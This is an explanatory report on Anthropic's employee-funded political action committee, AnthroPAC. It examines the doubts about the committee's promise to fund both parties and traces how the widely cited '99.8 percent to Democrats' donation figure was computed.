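# AnthroPAC's promise to fund both parties, and the doubts about it

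## AnthroPAC's launch and the reaction to it

AnthroPAC is the political action committee of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Employees contribute voluntarily, and the committee gives the money to candidates for Congress. On 3 April 2026, seven months before the midterm elections, Anthropic registered it with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that receives and publishes federal campaign finance reports. Reporters wrote that day that the committee would give to both Republicans and Democrats. Several allies of President Trump did not believe it. On 4 April the conservative news site Breitbart sided with them, claiming that 99 percent of past donations tied to Anthropic had gone to Democrats.

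Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026), a page in the election tracker of a publication that covers AI policy, put the committee's gifts to candidates at $198,250 as of 1 December, a small sum for American politics. The dispute was about whether Anthropic meant to deal evenly with the two parties, which mattered even to people who would never receive money from AnthroPAC. Anthropic was in open conflict with a Republican administration, its staff had a reputation for giving to Democrats, and the company wanted Congress to pass laws that would need votes from both parties.

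### What kind of committee it is

American law sets different rules for political money depending on who handles it, and much of the confusion about Anthropic's giving comes from failing to distinguish between different kinds of organisation.

AnthroPAC is a corporate PAC, or in the legal term a separate segregated fund. A company may not give its own money to candidates for federal office. It may set up a committee, invite employees to contribute, and let the committee give what they contributed. The Hill's *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026) gave the main rules: employees alone would fund AnthroPAC, federal law caps each person's contribution at $5,000 a year, and the committee must report its donations publicly through the FEC. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committees of the same type. (The cap confused at least one newsroom. The Washington Examiner's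 *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both* described it as $5,000 per candidate, when it limits what an employee may put into the committee.)

Employees could already give to candidates on their own, and many did. A corporate PAC pools their money, and the people who run the committee, rather than the individual donors, choose which candidates receive cheques carrying the company's name.

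AnthroPAC is not a super PAC, as the Washington Examiner pointed out at the launch. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from corporations as well as individuals and spend them on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It buys its own advertisements instead.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may do some election work so long as this is not its main activity, and that need not name its donors publicly. Three super PACs are tied to it: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Anthropic's donation apparently could not be used to influence elections, although The Hill, understandably, described it as money already put into the midterm race when AnthroPAC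 appeared. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the restriction later in April, and Anthropic (2026) confirmed it in July, when it gave another $20 million on the same terms.

Some politicians also run their own committees, called leadership PACs, to support other candidates and political activity. These are separate from the politicians' own campaigns, and corporate PACs can give to them.

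### What the pledge was

AnthroPAC's registration could not have included a promise of bipartisan giving, though people on both sides of the argument have treated the promise as if Anthropic had signed it. A new committee registers by filing a statement of organisation, a form of a few pages on which it gives its name and address, treasurer, custodian of records, bank and committee type. A corporate PAC must also identify the company behind it. Committees that belong to a candidate or a party state their party affiliation, but the form has no line for a corporate PAC to declare how it will divide its money between the parties.

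Anyone searching the FEC's records for AnthroPAC may open another committee's filing by mistake. AnthropPAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), with an extra "p", reached the agency on 6 April, three days after AnthroPAC's. It lists no connected organisation, and the committee has nothing to do with Anthropic. The committee's founder wrote in the space for miscellaneous text, "Please don't make the machines that kill us all".

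The pledge came from news coverage, and on 3 April nobody had publicly put their name to it. The Hill wrote, without naming a source, that it had "learned" that AnthroPAC was expected to give to candidates on both sides of the aisle and that a bipartisan board of directors would oversee it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) stated as fact, also without attribution, that the committee would donate to candidates from both parties. The Washington Examiner repeated the detail about the bipartisan board and added that the recipients would be candidates whose positions fit Anthropic's interests in federal AI policy. The three outlets published nearly the same details on the same day, so they probably had the same source, most likely someone at or close to the company.

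Anthropic had already said something similar about its other political money. When it announced the February gift, Anthropic wrote that Public First Action would work with Republicans, Democrats and independents who shared its priorities, including transparency rules for AI developers and export controls on chips. "These policies aren't partisan," the company added. But that statement described another organisation's programme and predated AnthroPAC.

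The evidence about AnthroPAC in Anthropic's own words comes from job advertisements. Anthropic's *Political Programs Manager*, an undated advertisement for someone to run AnthroPAC day to day, mentions a "bipartisan Steering Committee and Advisory Board" that the manager would serve. Anthropic's *Political Programs Lead* (2026), a fuller advertisement posted on 2 October for a more senior job, calls the company's political participation "bipartisan, disclosed, and governed by written criteria with oversight". It commits Anthropic and its committees to supporting candidates in both parties who care about the safe development of AI and about democratic governance. The advertisement is genuine, since Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reported on it for Fortune and linked to the company's own posting. Anthropic did not immediately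 respond to Forlini's request for comment.

Anthropic eventually put its name to the pledge in a recruitment notice, about six months after the launch. The pledge is weaker than the word "bipartisan" suggests. The phrase "on equal terms" appears twice in the notice, both times about the AI policy briefings that Anthropic will give candidates and their advisers from either party. The phrase is absent from the sentence about supporting candidates, where Anthropic commits to having recipients in both parties, subject to a test of their views. If more Democrats than Republicans passed the test, lopsided support would still be consistent with the notice.

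The board is less clearly described. The April reports refer to a "board of directors", the first advertisement to a steering committee and an advisory board, and the second to a "PAC board". These may all be one body under different names. None of the four texts names a member, so an outsider cannot check whether the board is bipartisan, or in what sense. Even a board with one Republican among seven members would count as bipartisan. It is also unclear how far the board decides alone, since according to the October advertisement, staff prepare recommendations for "the PAC board and company leadership" on whom to support.

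The law does not bind AnthroPAC to its promise to fund both parties. Federal rules govern who may contribute to the committee, how much, and what it must disclose, but not how it divides its money between parties. The written criteria might constrain it, but the advertisement gives only their two subjects, AI safety and democratic governance, and the people who wrote the criteria can presumably rewrite them. The remaining constraint is disclosure, since AnthroPAC must report its contributions to the FEC and anyone can count them. This matters for a company that wants to be believed in Washington, though it takes effect only after the money has been given.

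### The doubters

Sceptics responded within hours. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote "Both parties lol". The podcaster and former Trump administration official Katie Miller, the Trump political adviser Alex Bruesewitz and the journalist Jordan Schachtel also rejected the idea that AnthroPAC would be even-handed. The Hill's story on the launch attributed the reaction to a handful of Trump-aligned figures and explained it by Anthropic's bad relations with the administration and past donations to Democrats.

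The first ground needed little explaining that week, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company had sued, and a federal judge in California had just temporarily blocked the measure. The second was the claim that 99.8 percent of more than $200 million in donations tied to Anthropic since the 2020 election cycle had gone to Democrats. How anyone arrived at that sum, and whose money it counts, needs separate treatment, but the doubters inferred from it that future giving would follow the same pattern. Sacks offered no further argument in his three words, and readers who already had the figure in mind hardly needed one.

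It was reasonable to predict AnthroPAC's behaviour from how the same people had given money before, because the PAC was new and had no record of its own. If nearly all of that money went to one party, the burden of proof is on whoever expects a change.

The past personal donations of Anthropic's staff are good evidence of what they want, but weaker evidence of how their committee would give. People who give their own money to a candidate are mostly expressing a preference, while the managers of a corporate PAC spend other people's contributions on behalf of a company with business before Congress. Such a company has reason to donate to lawmakers who hold power over its business, whatever their party, in order to secure a hearing. In April 2026 Republicans held both chambers and the White House, so even a workforce made up entirely of Democrats could run a committee that gives heavily to Republicans.

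A New York reporter responded to the launch by joking that a maximum donation to Alex Bores would be next. Bores, a Democratic state legislator, was running for Congress in Manhattan as a supporter of AI safety regulation, and Anthropic was already linked to the race. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) had reported in February that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help Bores, after a super PAC funded by AI billionaires had spent $1.1 million on attacks.

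The joke works as a jab at a partisan committee, but it fits an issue-based one equally well, because Bores was the obvious recipient for anyone choosing on AI policy alone. The Republican arm of the same network was meanwhile spending roughly $250,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An observer could therefore have learned very little from a gift to Bores about whether AnthroPAC was choosing by party or by issue, and would have needed to see the other recipients.

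### Three different doubts

"Both parties lol" can mean several things, and they do not stand or fall together.

Taken literally, the accusation is that AnthroPAC would give only to Democrats. This is what the April critics most plainly implied, and it is the easiest version to test, since a single donation to a Republican would refute it. That also makes it a weak challenge, because a committee that expected the accusation could refute it for a few thousand dollars.

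A more careful sceptic would have predicted that AnthroPAC would give most of its money to Democrats and just enough to Republicans to justify the word "bipartisan". Testing that prediction requires comparing the dollars given to each party as well as the number of recipients. It also matters which Republicans received money and when, because a donation made after a wave of bad press is weaker evidence of a commitment to fund both parties than one made before it. People don't agree on how small a share must be to count as token, and Anthropic never named a proportion, so the fairest benchmark is probably how other companies' committees divide their money. Sacks's remark is compatible with this prediction, although neither Sacks nor anyone else spelled it out.

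The third possibility is that AnthroPAC would split its money evenly, but as a front. Anthropic would have a balanced record to show Republicans, while the money that could change elections travelled by other routes and favoured Democrats. No critic seems to have put it this way in April, but it is the strongest form of the objection because nothing AnthroPAC does with its own money can answer it. An exactly equal split would resolve the other two doubts, but it would also be expected if this one were correct.

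The difference in scale makes the suspicion plausible. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in one day in February. For AnthroPAC to collect that much in a year, 4,000 employees would each have to give the $5,000 maximum. By 14 October it had raised $403,937, according to Transformer, or about what 81 maximum contributions would bring in. Anthropic's advertisement for a new political lead also gives the suspicion some support. The job includes running the company's giving "as one portfolio", which covers the employee-funded PAC, programmes for voluntary giving by staff, and corporate contributions where the law allows them. Outsiders may fairly judge these together if the company manages them that way.

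But a front needs partisan money behind it, and the most obvious source, Public First Action's network, is not clearly partisan. It has a Republican arm, and Anthropic's $40 million came with the condition that it not be used for elections. According to Axios's account of its first-quarter filing, the network's bipartisan super PAC sent $740,000 to the Democratic arm and $300,000 to the Republican one, a ratio of about five to two, far from 99 to 1. Personal donations by executives and staff are a separate matter, since the company does not choose where they go. Whether they count depends on whether one is judging Anthropic's conduct or the sympathies of the people who work there, and the critics in April, who cited a single percentage, did not distinguish the two.

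## How the 99 percent figure was computed

The percentage that the April critics relied on began as a dollar total published in 2025. That August, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, approved Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as AI vendors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* (2025) questioned the approval because Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors had given Democrats more than $174 million in recent election cycles. Within a year, other publishers had raised the total to $611 million, added a Democratic share of 99.8 percent, and repeatedly changed their description of whose donations it included.

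### From $174 million to $611 million

The Examiner did not report how much the same people had given to Republicans, so readers could not calculate a percentage from its article. It listed amounts for four donors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given Democrats more than $214,000. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, had given more than $20 million before joining Anthropic's board in May 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had given $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, had given $5.6 million to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign and invested $500 million in Anthropic. These donations total about $64 million. The article also named Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, without an amount, and did not explain the other $110 million.

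Descriptions of the donors soon became less precise. Near the end of the same article, a paraphrase of an unnamed former Trump official attributed more than $175 million to "Anthropic and its backers". AIgazine, a small AI news site, left out the backers and wrote that Anthropic itself had sent more than $174 million to Democratic causes.

Breitbart published the next version in March 2026, after the Pentagon dispute had made Anthropic's politics national news. It put the total at more than $200 million since the 2020 election cycle and attributed the money to Anthropic's founders, board members and employees. It also gave the share that went to Democrats, 99.8 percent. In an April article about AnthroPAC, Breitbart shortened this to 99 percent of the company's past donations.

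The April wording is wrong if read literally. *Anthropic*, a page of Transformer's election tracker, lists corporate gifts only to Public First Action, which is not a Democratic organisation. The tracker lists employees' gifts separately, with a note that they come from individuals and may not reflect the company's views.

In June the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, released *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. The executive summary put political giving at more than $611 million and the Democratic share again at 99.8 percent. This time the donors were "Effective Altruist megadonors" and Anthropic's co-founders, board members, investors and employees. The summary listed Moskovitz, Hastings, Bankman-Fried and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman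 as the main funders, but gave an amount only for Moskovitz, $135 million, all of it to Democrats.

The group's press release applied the same percentage to far fewer people. Buzzetti wrote in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* that 99.8 percent of donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees had gone to Democrats, a count that leaves out the investors and the megadonors. Buzzetti also claimed that effective altruist groups had spent $6 billion supporting Democrats and left-wing causes. According to the summary, $3.9 billion of the money already spent was grants from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder associated with Moskovitz. The $611 million in political donations is only about a tenth of the $6 billion.

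The New York Post spread both versions of the figure. In June its reporter Lydia Moynihan described a network of donors around Coefficient Giving that had given to candidates "99.8% of whom are Democrats", according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That wording makes the figure a share of candidates, whereas the Bull Moose Project had calculated a share of dollars. In November Moynihan (2026) applied the 99.8 percent to Anthropic's board, founders and employees in *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* and credited the Bull Moose Project.

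It is unclear who first calculated the figure. The earliest known appearance of the 99.8 percent is in Breitbart's March article. Fox News reported much of the same information that month, including Hastings's $20 million, for which it cited the Washington Examiner, and Moskovitz's $38 million. Its article gave neither the $200 million total nor a percentage, so the calculation was probably not yet in wide circulation. The Bull Moose Project is an obvious candidate because its press release gives the same percentage and the same three groups of donors as Breitbart's article, but the release came out three months later. The group may have shown Breitbart early work or copied Breitbart, or both may have drawn on someone else.

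The 99.8 percent share appears with both the $200 million total and the $611 million total, which is some reason to suspect copying. That share would leave $400,000 going elsewhere in the first case and $1.2 million in the second. For both figures to be right, about 0.2 percent of the extra $411 million must also have gone elsewhere. That is possible, since any list made up mostly of huge Democratic donors will come out above 99 percent. Still, the total tripled and the list of donors changed, so a share that stayed the same to the decimal looks more like a reused figure than a new calculation.

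### What the March total contains

Breitbart's breakdown of the $200 million does not fit its description of the donors as founders, board members and employees. Some $110 million, more than half the total, came from Moskovitz, whom Breitbart itself calls an early investor. Another $20 million came from Hastings, who sits on the board but gave the money before he joined.

Anthropic's employees gave $998,000, about half a percent of the total. Of this, 82 percent went to Democrats.

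Breitbart reports that Amodei gave $103,600, which brings the identified money to about $131 million. At least $69 million, roughly a third of the total, remains unexplained, and its donors must also be overwhelmingly Democratic. If the total is exactly $200 million, the non-Democratic money is $400,000. About $180,000 of that came from employees, so only about $220,000 of the unexplained $69 million can be non-Democratic.

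Sums this large can hardly have come from staff, whom the count already includes. The most likely sources are other wealthy people whom the compiler associated with Anthropic. The Examiner's list includes Schmidt and Bankman-Fried, and the Bull Moose Project's list includes Hoffman. Brice and Rapp (2024), in *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted*, examined FEC records for Fortune and found that Hoffman had given Democrats more than $55 million in four years. His donations alone would fill most of the gap. If they were included, a count of Anthropic's donations would contain money from a man whom Brice and Rapp describe as a founding investor in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. This explanation is a guess based on the size of the gap, and a different combination of donors could fill it just as well.

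### The share for each group

The Democratic share depends heavily on which donors are counted as Anthropic's. The table starts with employees and adds one donor at a time, using Breitbart's amounts and the assumption that all the money from Amodei, Hastings and Moskovitz went to Democrats.

| Whose donations | Total | To Democrats | Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | $998,000 | $818,000 | 82% |
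| Employees and founders (Amodei only) | $1.10 million | $0.92 million | 84% |
| The same, plus Hastings | $21.1 million | $20.9 million | 99.1% |
| The same, plus Moskovitz | $131.1 million | $130.9 million | 99.9% |
| Breitbart's whole circle | over $200 million | over $199 million | 99.8% (as published) |

The second row uses Amodei's donations to represent those of all seven co-founders, which probably makes little difference. In *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, Shultz (2026) writes that before Brown's recent turn to Republicans, his donations were sparse and did not go to Republican candidates. The share in the second row rises to 85 percent if the Examiner's $214,000 for Amodei replaces Breitbart's $103,600. The second row may also count Amodei twice, since a chief executive is an employee and Breitbart's $998,000 may already include those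 gifts. In that case the second row is the same as the first, and the rest of the staff gave about 80 percent to Democrats.

Hastings's donations alone raise the share from 84 to 99 percent. He made all of them when he was not on Anthropic's board.

The third row can also be used to check the claim in the Bull Moose Project's press release, because it covers only founders, board and employees. The Democratic share in that row is 99.1 percent. Since about $180,000 of employees' money went elsewhere, total donations would have to be around $90 million for the share to reach 99.8 percent. Moskovitz is the only donor with a published amount large enough to make up the difference, and he belongs to none of the three groups. So the press release's percentage for insiders seems to be possible only if his money is included.

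The Bull Moose Project's one possible defense is that some of the 18 percent of employees' donations that did not go to Democrats may have gone to independents or to committees with no party, rather than to Republicans. Comparing only Democratic and Republican donations would leave that money out and produce a higher Democratic share. The 82 percent and the 99.8 percent would then measure slightly different things, so it would be wrong to combine them. Even so, if a substantial part of the 18 percent went to Republicans, the employees' Democratic share would be well below the headline figure.

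### Why one or two donors decide the result

A share of total dollars is a weighted average. Each donor's own split between the parties counts in proportion to the amount given:

Democratic share of the total = sum over donors of (donor's part of all dollars × donor's own Democratic share)

Moskovitz accounts for 55 percent of the $200 million total, Hastings for 10 percent, and all of Anthropic's employees together for 0.5 percent. The employees' political opinions can therefore change the result by at most half a percentage point.

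If every employee had given only to Republicans, the $818,000 that went to Democrats would have gone to Republicans instead, and the non-Democratic money would have risen from $400,000 to about $1.2 million. Democrats would have received 99.4 percent of the $200 million, so Breitbart could have run the same headline about 99 percent of donations going to Democrats.

This makes the figure almost useless for predicting what AnthroPAC would do. Even if Moskovitz could contribute to the committee, he would face the same $5,000 annual cap as an engineer, so the differences in wealth that produce the 99.8 percent would matter little.

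The employees' 82 percent is more relevant, but it is also weighted by dollars, so a few large donors may dominate it, and a count of donors might look different. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* says that the FEC lists an individual's donations only once they total $200, which leaves out the smallest donors. The employer listed for a donor is also sometimes out of date. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. An error of that size is negligible in a total of $200 million but would be nearly 2 percent of the employees' $998,000.

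### Donations from before Anthropic existed

Breitbart's count starts with the 2020 election cycle, which ended in November 2020, before Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021. The count therefore includes a full presidential cycle of donations from people who could not have had a connection with Anthropic when they gave.

Much of Moskovitz's giving dates from that period. Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz* reported at the time that he had given at least $22 million to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Biden, in six weeks before the 2020 election, on top of $1 million in July. The Wikipedia article *Dustin Moskovitz* puts his support for Biden at $24 million and says that contributions listed under Asana, the software company he ran, reached about $45 million that cycle, nearly all from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Depending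 on which figure the compiler used, between a fifth and two fifths of the $110 million predates Anthropic's founding.

Bankman-Fried gave $5.6 million to Biden's 2020 campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reports that Amodei gave $5,000 to a Biden fundraising committee in 2020, while he was vice president of research at OpenAI.

A critic can fairly answer that people do not change their convictions on the day they buy shares or join a board. The older donations are therefore good evidence of what Hastings or Moskovitz believes, but they do little to show that Anthropic ran a political operation, which is what "the company's past donations" suggests.

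### Totals that do not agree

The two figures for Amodei, $103,600 in Breitbart and more than $214,000 in the Washington Examiner, may cover different years. The Examiner wrote of "recent election cycles" and listed Hillary Clinton as a recipient. Clinton last ran for office in 2016, so at least part of the larger total must predate the period Breitbart covered. Double counting could also have contributed to the difference. A gift to a joint fundraising committee, which collects money for a candidate and a party together, can appear in FEC records once when the committee receives it and again when the committee passes it on. The Examiner's total is slightly more than twice Breitbart's, which is consistent with double counting but doesn't prove it.

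A bigger problem with Breitbart's account is that it names Clinton as a leading recipient in a count that Breitbart says starts with the 2020 cycle, after her presidential campaign had ended. Most likely, either the count starts earlier than Breitbart wrote, or someone took the recipients' names from an older list and the amounts from a newer one.

Moskovitz was the obvious source of Clinton money. The Forward reported in 2016 that he had given $35 million to Clinton and her allies, starting with $20 million in September and adding $15 million for super PACs and turnout efforts. The totals published for his later gifts allow a rough check on whether Breitbart's $110 million includes that money:

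| Election | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $24 million | $45 million |
| 2024 | $38 million | $48 million |
| Total from 2020 on | $62 million | $93 million |
| Total with 2016 added | $97 million | $128 million |

The 2024 figure is a range because some donations may have been counted twice. The Wikipedia article lists $10 million through Future Forward and "a further $38 million via Asana", for a total of $48 million. But campaign finance databases often group individual donations by the donor's employer, so the same gift can appear under both Moskovitz and Asana. If that happened here, the true amount may be nearer the $38 million that the Washington Examiner reported.

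Breitbart's $110 million is above the range for 2020 onwards but within the range that includes 2016. Together with Clinton's name on the list, this suggests that the count includes 2016 money. The evidence is not conclusive, because the table has no figure for the 2022 midterms, and donations from that cycle could explain the gap instead. Brice and Rapp found that Moskovitz gave Democrats more than $55 million between 2020 and 20 September 2024. If he gave nearly all of his 2024 money after that date, his total from 2020 onwards would be about $103 million, without counting 2016.

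The Bull Moose Project's figure of $135 million is $25 million higher still. It could include more years, Tuna's donations, or gifts that Breitbart missed. By every count, Moskovitz has given Democrats an enormous amount of money, and correcting the total in either direction would barely change the percentage.

### Which investors count

Including investors makes the calculation much more arbitrary, because Anthropic has many of them and their politics differ. Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, published by Fortune in March, that some of them held opposite views. If the calculation includes Moskovitz's donations because he invested in the company, it should also include the other investors' donations, including any to Republicans.

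If Breitbart's list had included one investor who had given $50 million to Republicans, the Democratic share would have dropped from 99.8 to about 80 percent, without any change in what Anthropic or its staff had done. Brice and Rapp found that the conservative venture capitalists Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were the next-largest donors after Hoffman and Moskovitz.

A wider list of investors would also include more on the left. *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, notes that the Omidyar Network bought about 50,000 Anthropic shares in 2024 and that the Ford Foundation bought $5 million worth. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, has funded left-of-centre political groups through related organisations. A complete count might still lean strongly Democratic, but it would need a rule for whom to include, such as everyone above a certain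 stake. The Washington Examiner did not give such a rule for its $174 million figure.

### What the critics can still argue

Even at 82 percent, Anthropic employees gave Democrats about $4.60 for every dollar that went anywhere else. A Republican who heard that number instead of 99.8 percent would still have good reason to think most donors at Anthropic favored Democrats.

The 18 percent of Anthropic employees' donations that did not go to Democrats is fairly ordinary for the technology industry, though. Pardes and Burke analysed donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta for The Information and found that 15 percent went to Republicans in the 2022 midterm cycle, up from 5 percent in 2020 and 8 percent in 2018. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's 18 percent includes any money that went to neither party. But it doesn't suggest that Anthropic's staff were much further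 to the left than employees of the big companies. If their donations make a bipartisan corporate PAC implausible, the same objection applies to most of Silicon Valley.

Critics have a better case when they point to the board. Directors oversee the chief executive, and their politics can matter to a company in a way that a junior engineer's do not. Hastings's donations were public before he became a director, so whoever chose him either didn't mind them or liked them. This is a reasonable point about Anthropic's leadership, and no correction to the arithmetic changes it. But the board also includes Chris Liddell, an official in Trump's first administration, as Fox News noted in the same article that listed the company's Democratic connections.

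Moskovitz is harder to classify because an early investor can have real influence. The Bull Moose Project's larger argument is that he is central to a network whose donations, grants to AI safety groups and lobbying by Anthropic all serve the same goals. That could be true even if employees had split their own donations evenly between the parties. The group would need evidence that Moskovitz or his grantees affect what Anthropic does, such as whom its committee supports, and a percentage of past donations is not evidence of that.

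In April, the employees' donation record was the best starting point for predicting how AnthroPAC would give. If the committee followed its contributors' habits, it would send about four dollars in five to Democrats. That is close to what the more careful sceptics would have predicted, and far from giving to only one party.

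## Anthropic's political record and stated aims

Besides donations, critics of Anthropic can point out that its chief executive attacked Trump before the 2024 election, that it hired officials from the Biden White House, and that in 2025 it lobbied against a measure the Trump administration wanted. Defenders can point to a former Trump official on its board and Republican lobbyists on its payroll. These points are largely accurate, but on their own they do little to settle how Anthropic will treat the two parties, which will probably depend on what it wants from them.

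### Remarks, hires and a fight over state laws

Amodei backed Kamala Harris in a Facebook post before the 2024 election, calling her "the steadier hand and the more trustworthy leader", according to The Daily Wire's *DOD awards massive AI contract*. He had also called Trump a "serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law" and likened him to a "feudal warlord", the Washington Examiner reported. In a leaked internal message from February 2026, Amodei told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump, according to Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*.

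Like the staff's donations, these remarks indicate personal opinion better than they predict how the company would behave. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once compared Trump to Hitler and gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign, then praised Trump after he announced the Stargate AI venture. Amodei has not made a similar reversal. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) praised several of the administration's policies but did not retract any of his remarks about the president.

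Anthropic has also hired former Biden officials. Tarun Chhabra, who heads national security policy at Anthropic, coordinated technology and national security at the National Security Council under Biden. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic aide to Biden, joined in March 2025 and became head of beneficial deployments. The Daily Beast's *Biden staffers find powerful new home to keep up fight against Trump* reports that Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, advises the company. A former Trump official told the Examiner that Anthropic was "a safe haven for Biden officials".

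In August 2026, after AnthroPAC's launch, Anthropic also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had worked in the Obama White House, as its first chief global affairs officer. He would manage relations with the US government, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. A company trying only to please a Republican administration would probably have picked someone else.

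Republicans had put a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that by May 2025 Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against the ban and had irritated White House officials. On 5 June, Amodei published a guest essay in The New York Times asking Congress for a national transparency rule instead. OpenAI and Google had supported the ban.

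This is the weakest evidence of partisanship on the list. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 after the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn forced the vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 52 of them voted the way Anthropic wanted. The margin overstates their agreement, since senators often join a winning side once the outcome is clear, but a Republican led the effort to remove the ban.

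### The record on the other side

Amodei gave the fullest version of the defence in an October 2025 statement. He wrote that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan and supported his efforts to expand energy supply. Amodei had attended an energy summit in Pennsylvania with Trump, and other executives had gone to White House events on health care and on AI education. The company also held a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and sold Claude to federal agencies for $1.

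Most AI companies did some of this, and none of it was much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. A firm that sells to the government would be expected to attend a president's events, whatever its executives think of him. Still, Anthropic's attendance counts against the idea that it refused to deal with Republicans. The company kept attending even after relations had broken down. Forlini noted that Amodei went to the White House on 29 September 2026 and signed an accord on self-regulation with other AI executives.

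Anthropic's appointments are harder to dismiss as evidence of bipartisanship. On 13 February 2026 it put Chris Liddell, who had been Trump's deputy chief of staff for policy coordination, on its board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). AnthroPAC did not exist for another seven weeks, so Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen him to answer complaints about it. In 2025 the company had also formed a national security advisory council with former officials from both parties. Its members include Jill Hruby, who ran the nuclear security agency under Biden, and, according to Amodei, senior officials from Trump's first administration.

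Anthropic's lobbyists also come from both parties. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* names two on staff: Rachel Appleton, a former Democratic counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Mary Croghan, a former senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee who also worked in the White House. Anthropic had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two outside firms founded by Republicans, Acquia Group and Continental Strategy. It had paid about $250,000 to Tower 19, which is aligned with Democrats, and had just hired a second Democratic firm, Avenue Solutions.

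Anthropic paid Republican lobbying firms roughly four dollars for every dollar it paid a Democratic one. The company chose these recipients, so the ratio is better evidence of its conduct than its employees' personal donations are. It is still an imperfect guide to AnthroPAC, because lobbying firms sell a service and their Republican partners need not share a client's politics.

The same article reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending rose 511 percent during Trump's second term, from $180,000 a month to $1.1 million. Those figures are actually quarterly, and the lower one is from early 2024, when Biden was president, so some of the growth had nothing to do with Trump. Spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in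 the same period and Google about $6.5 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter.

A critic who accepts all of this could still object to how the jobs are divided. The people with Democratic backgrounds run national security policy and government relations, while most of the Republicans advise the company or lobby for it. Liddell is the exception because, as a director, he helps oversee the chief executive.

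### What Anthropic wants, and who agrees

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action in February, it said it hoped to advance transparency rules for the companies building the most powerful models, targeted regulation of the nearest dangers (biological weapons and cyberattacks), export controls on AI chips, and a strong federal framework. It opposed letting federal law override state laws (preemption) until such a framework existed.

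In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed further duties in its Advanced AI Framework for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous models, but left the method open. By July, it was calling transparency alone "insufficient".

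AI transparency rules have backers in both parties. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require transparency and outside audits. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, joined them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Obernolte and Trahan's argument that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties". In July the two introduced a version of the draft as the FRONTIER Act.

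Some senior Republicans would also accept safeguards that go beyond disclosure. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told Raw Story that his bill to track AI's national security risks was "pretty modest". Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that congressional sources saw the bill as the only viable option before 2027.

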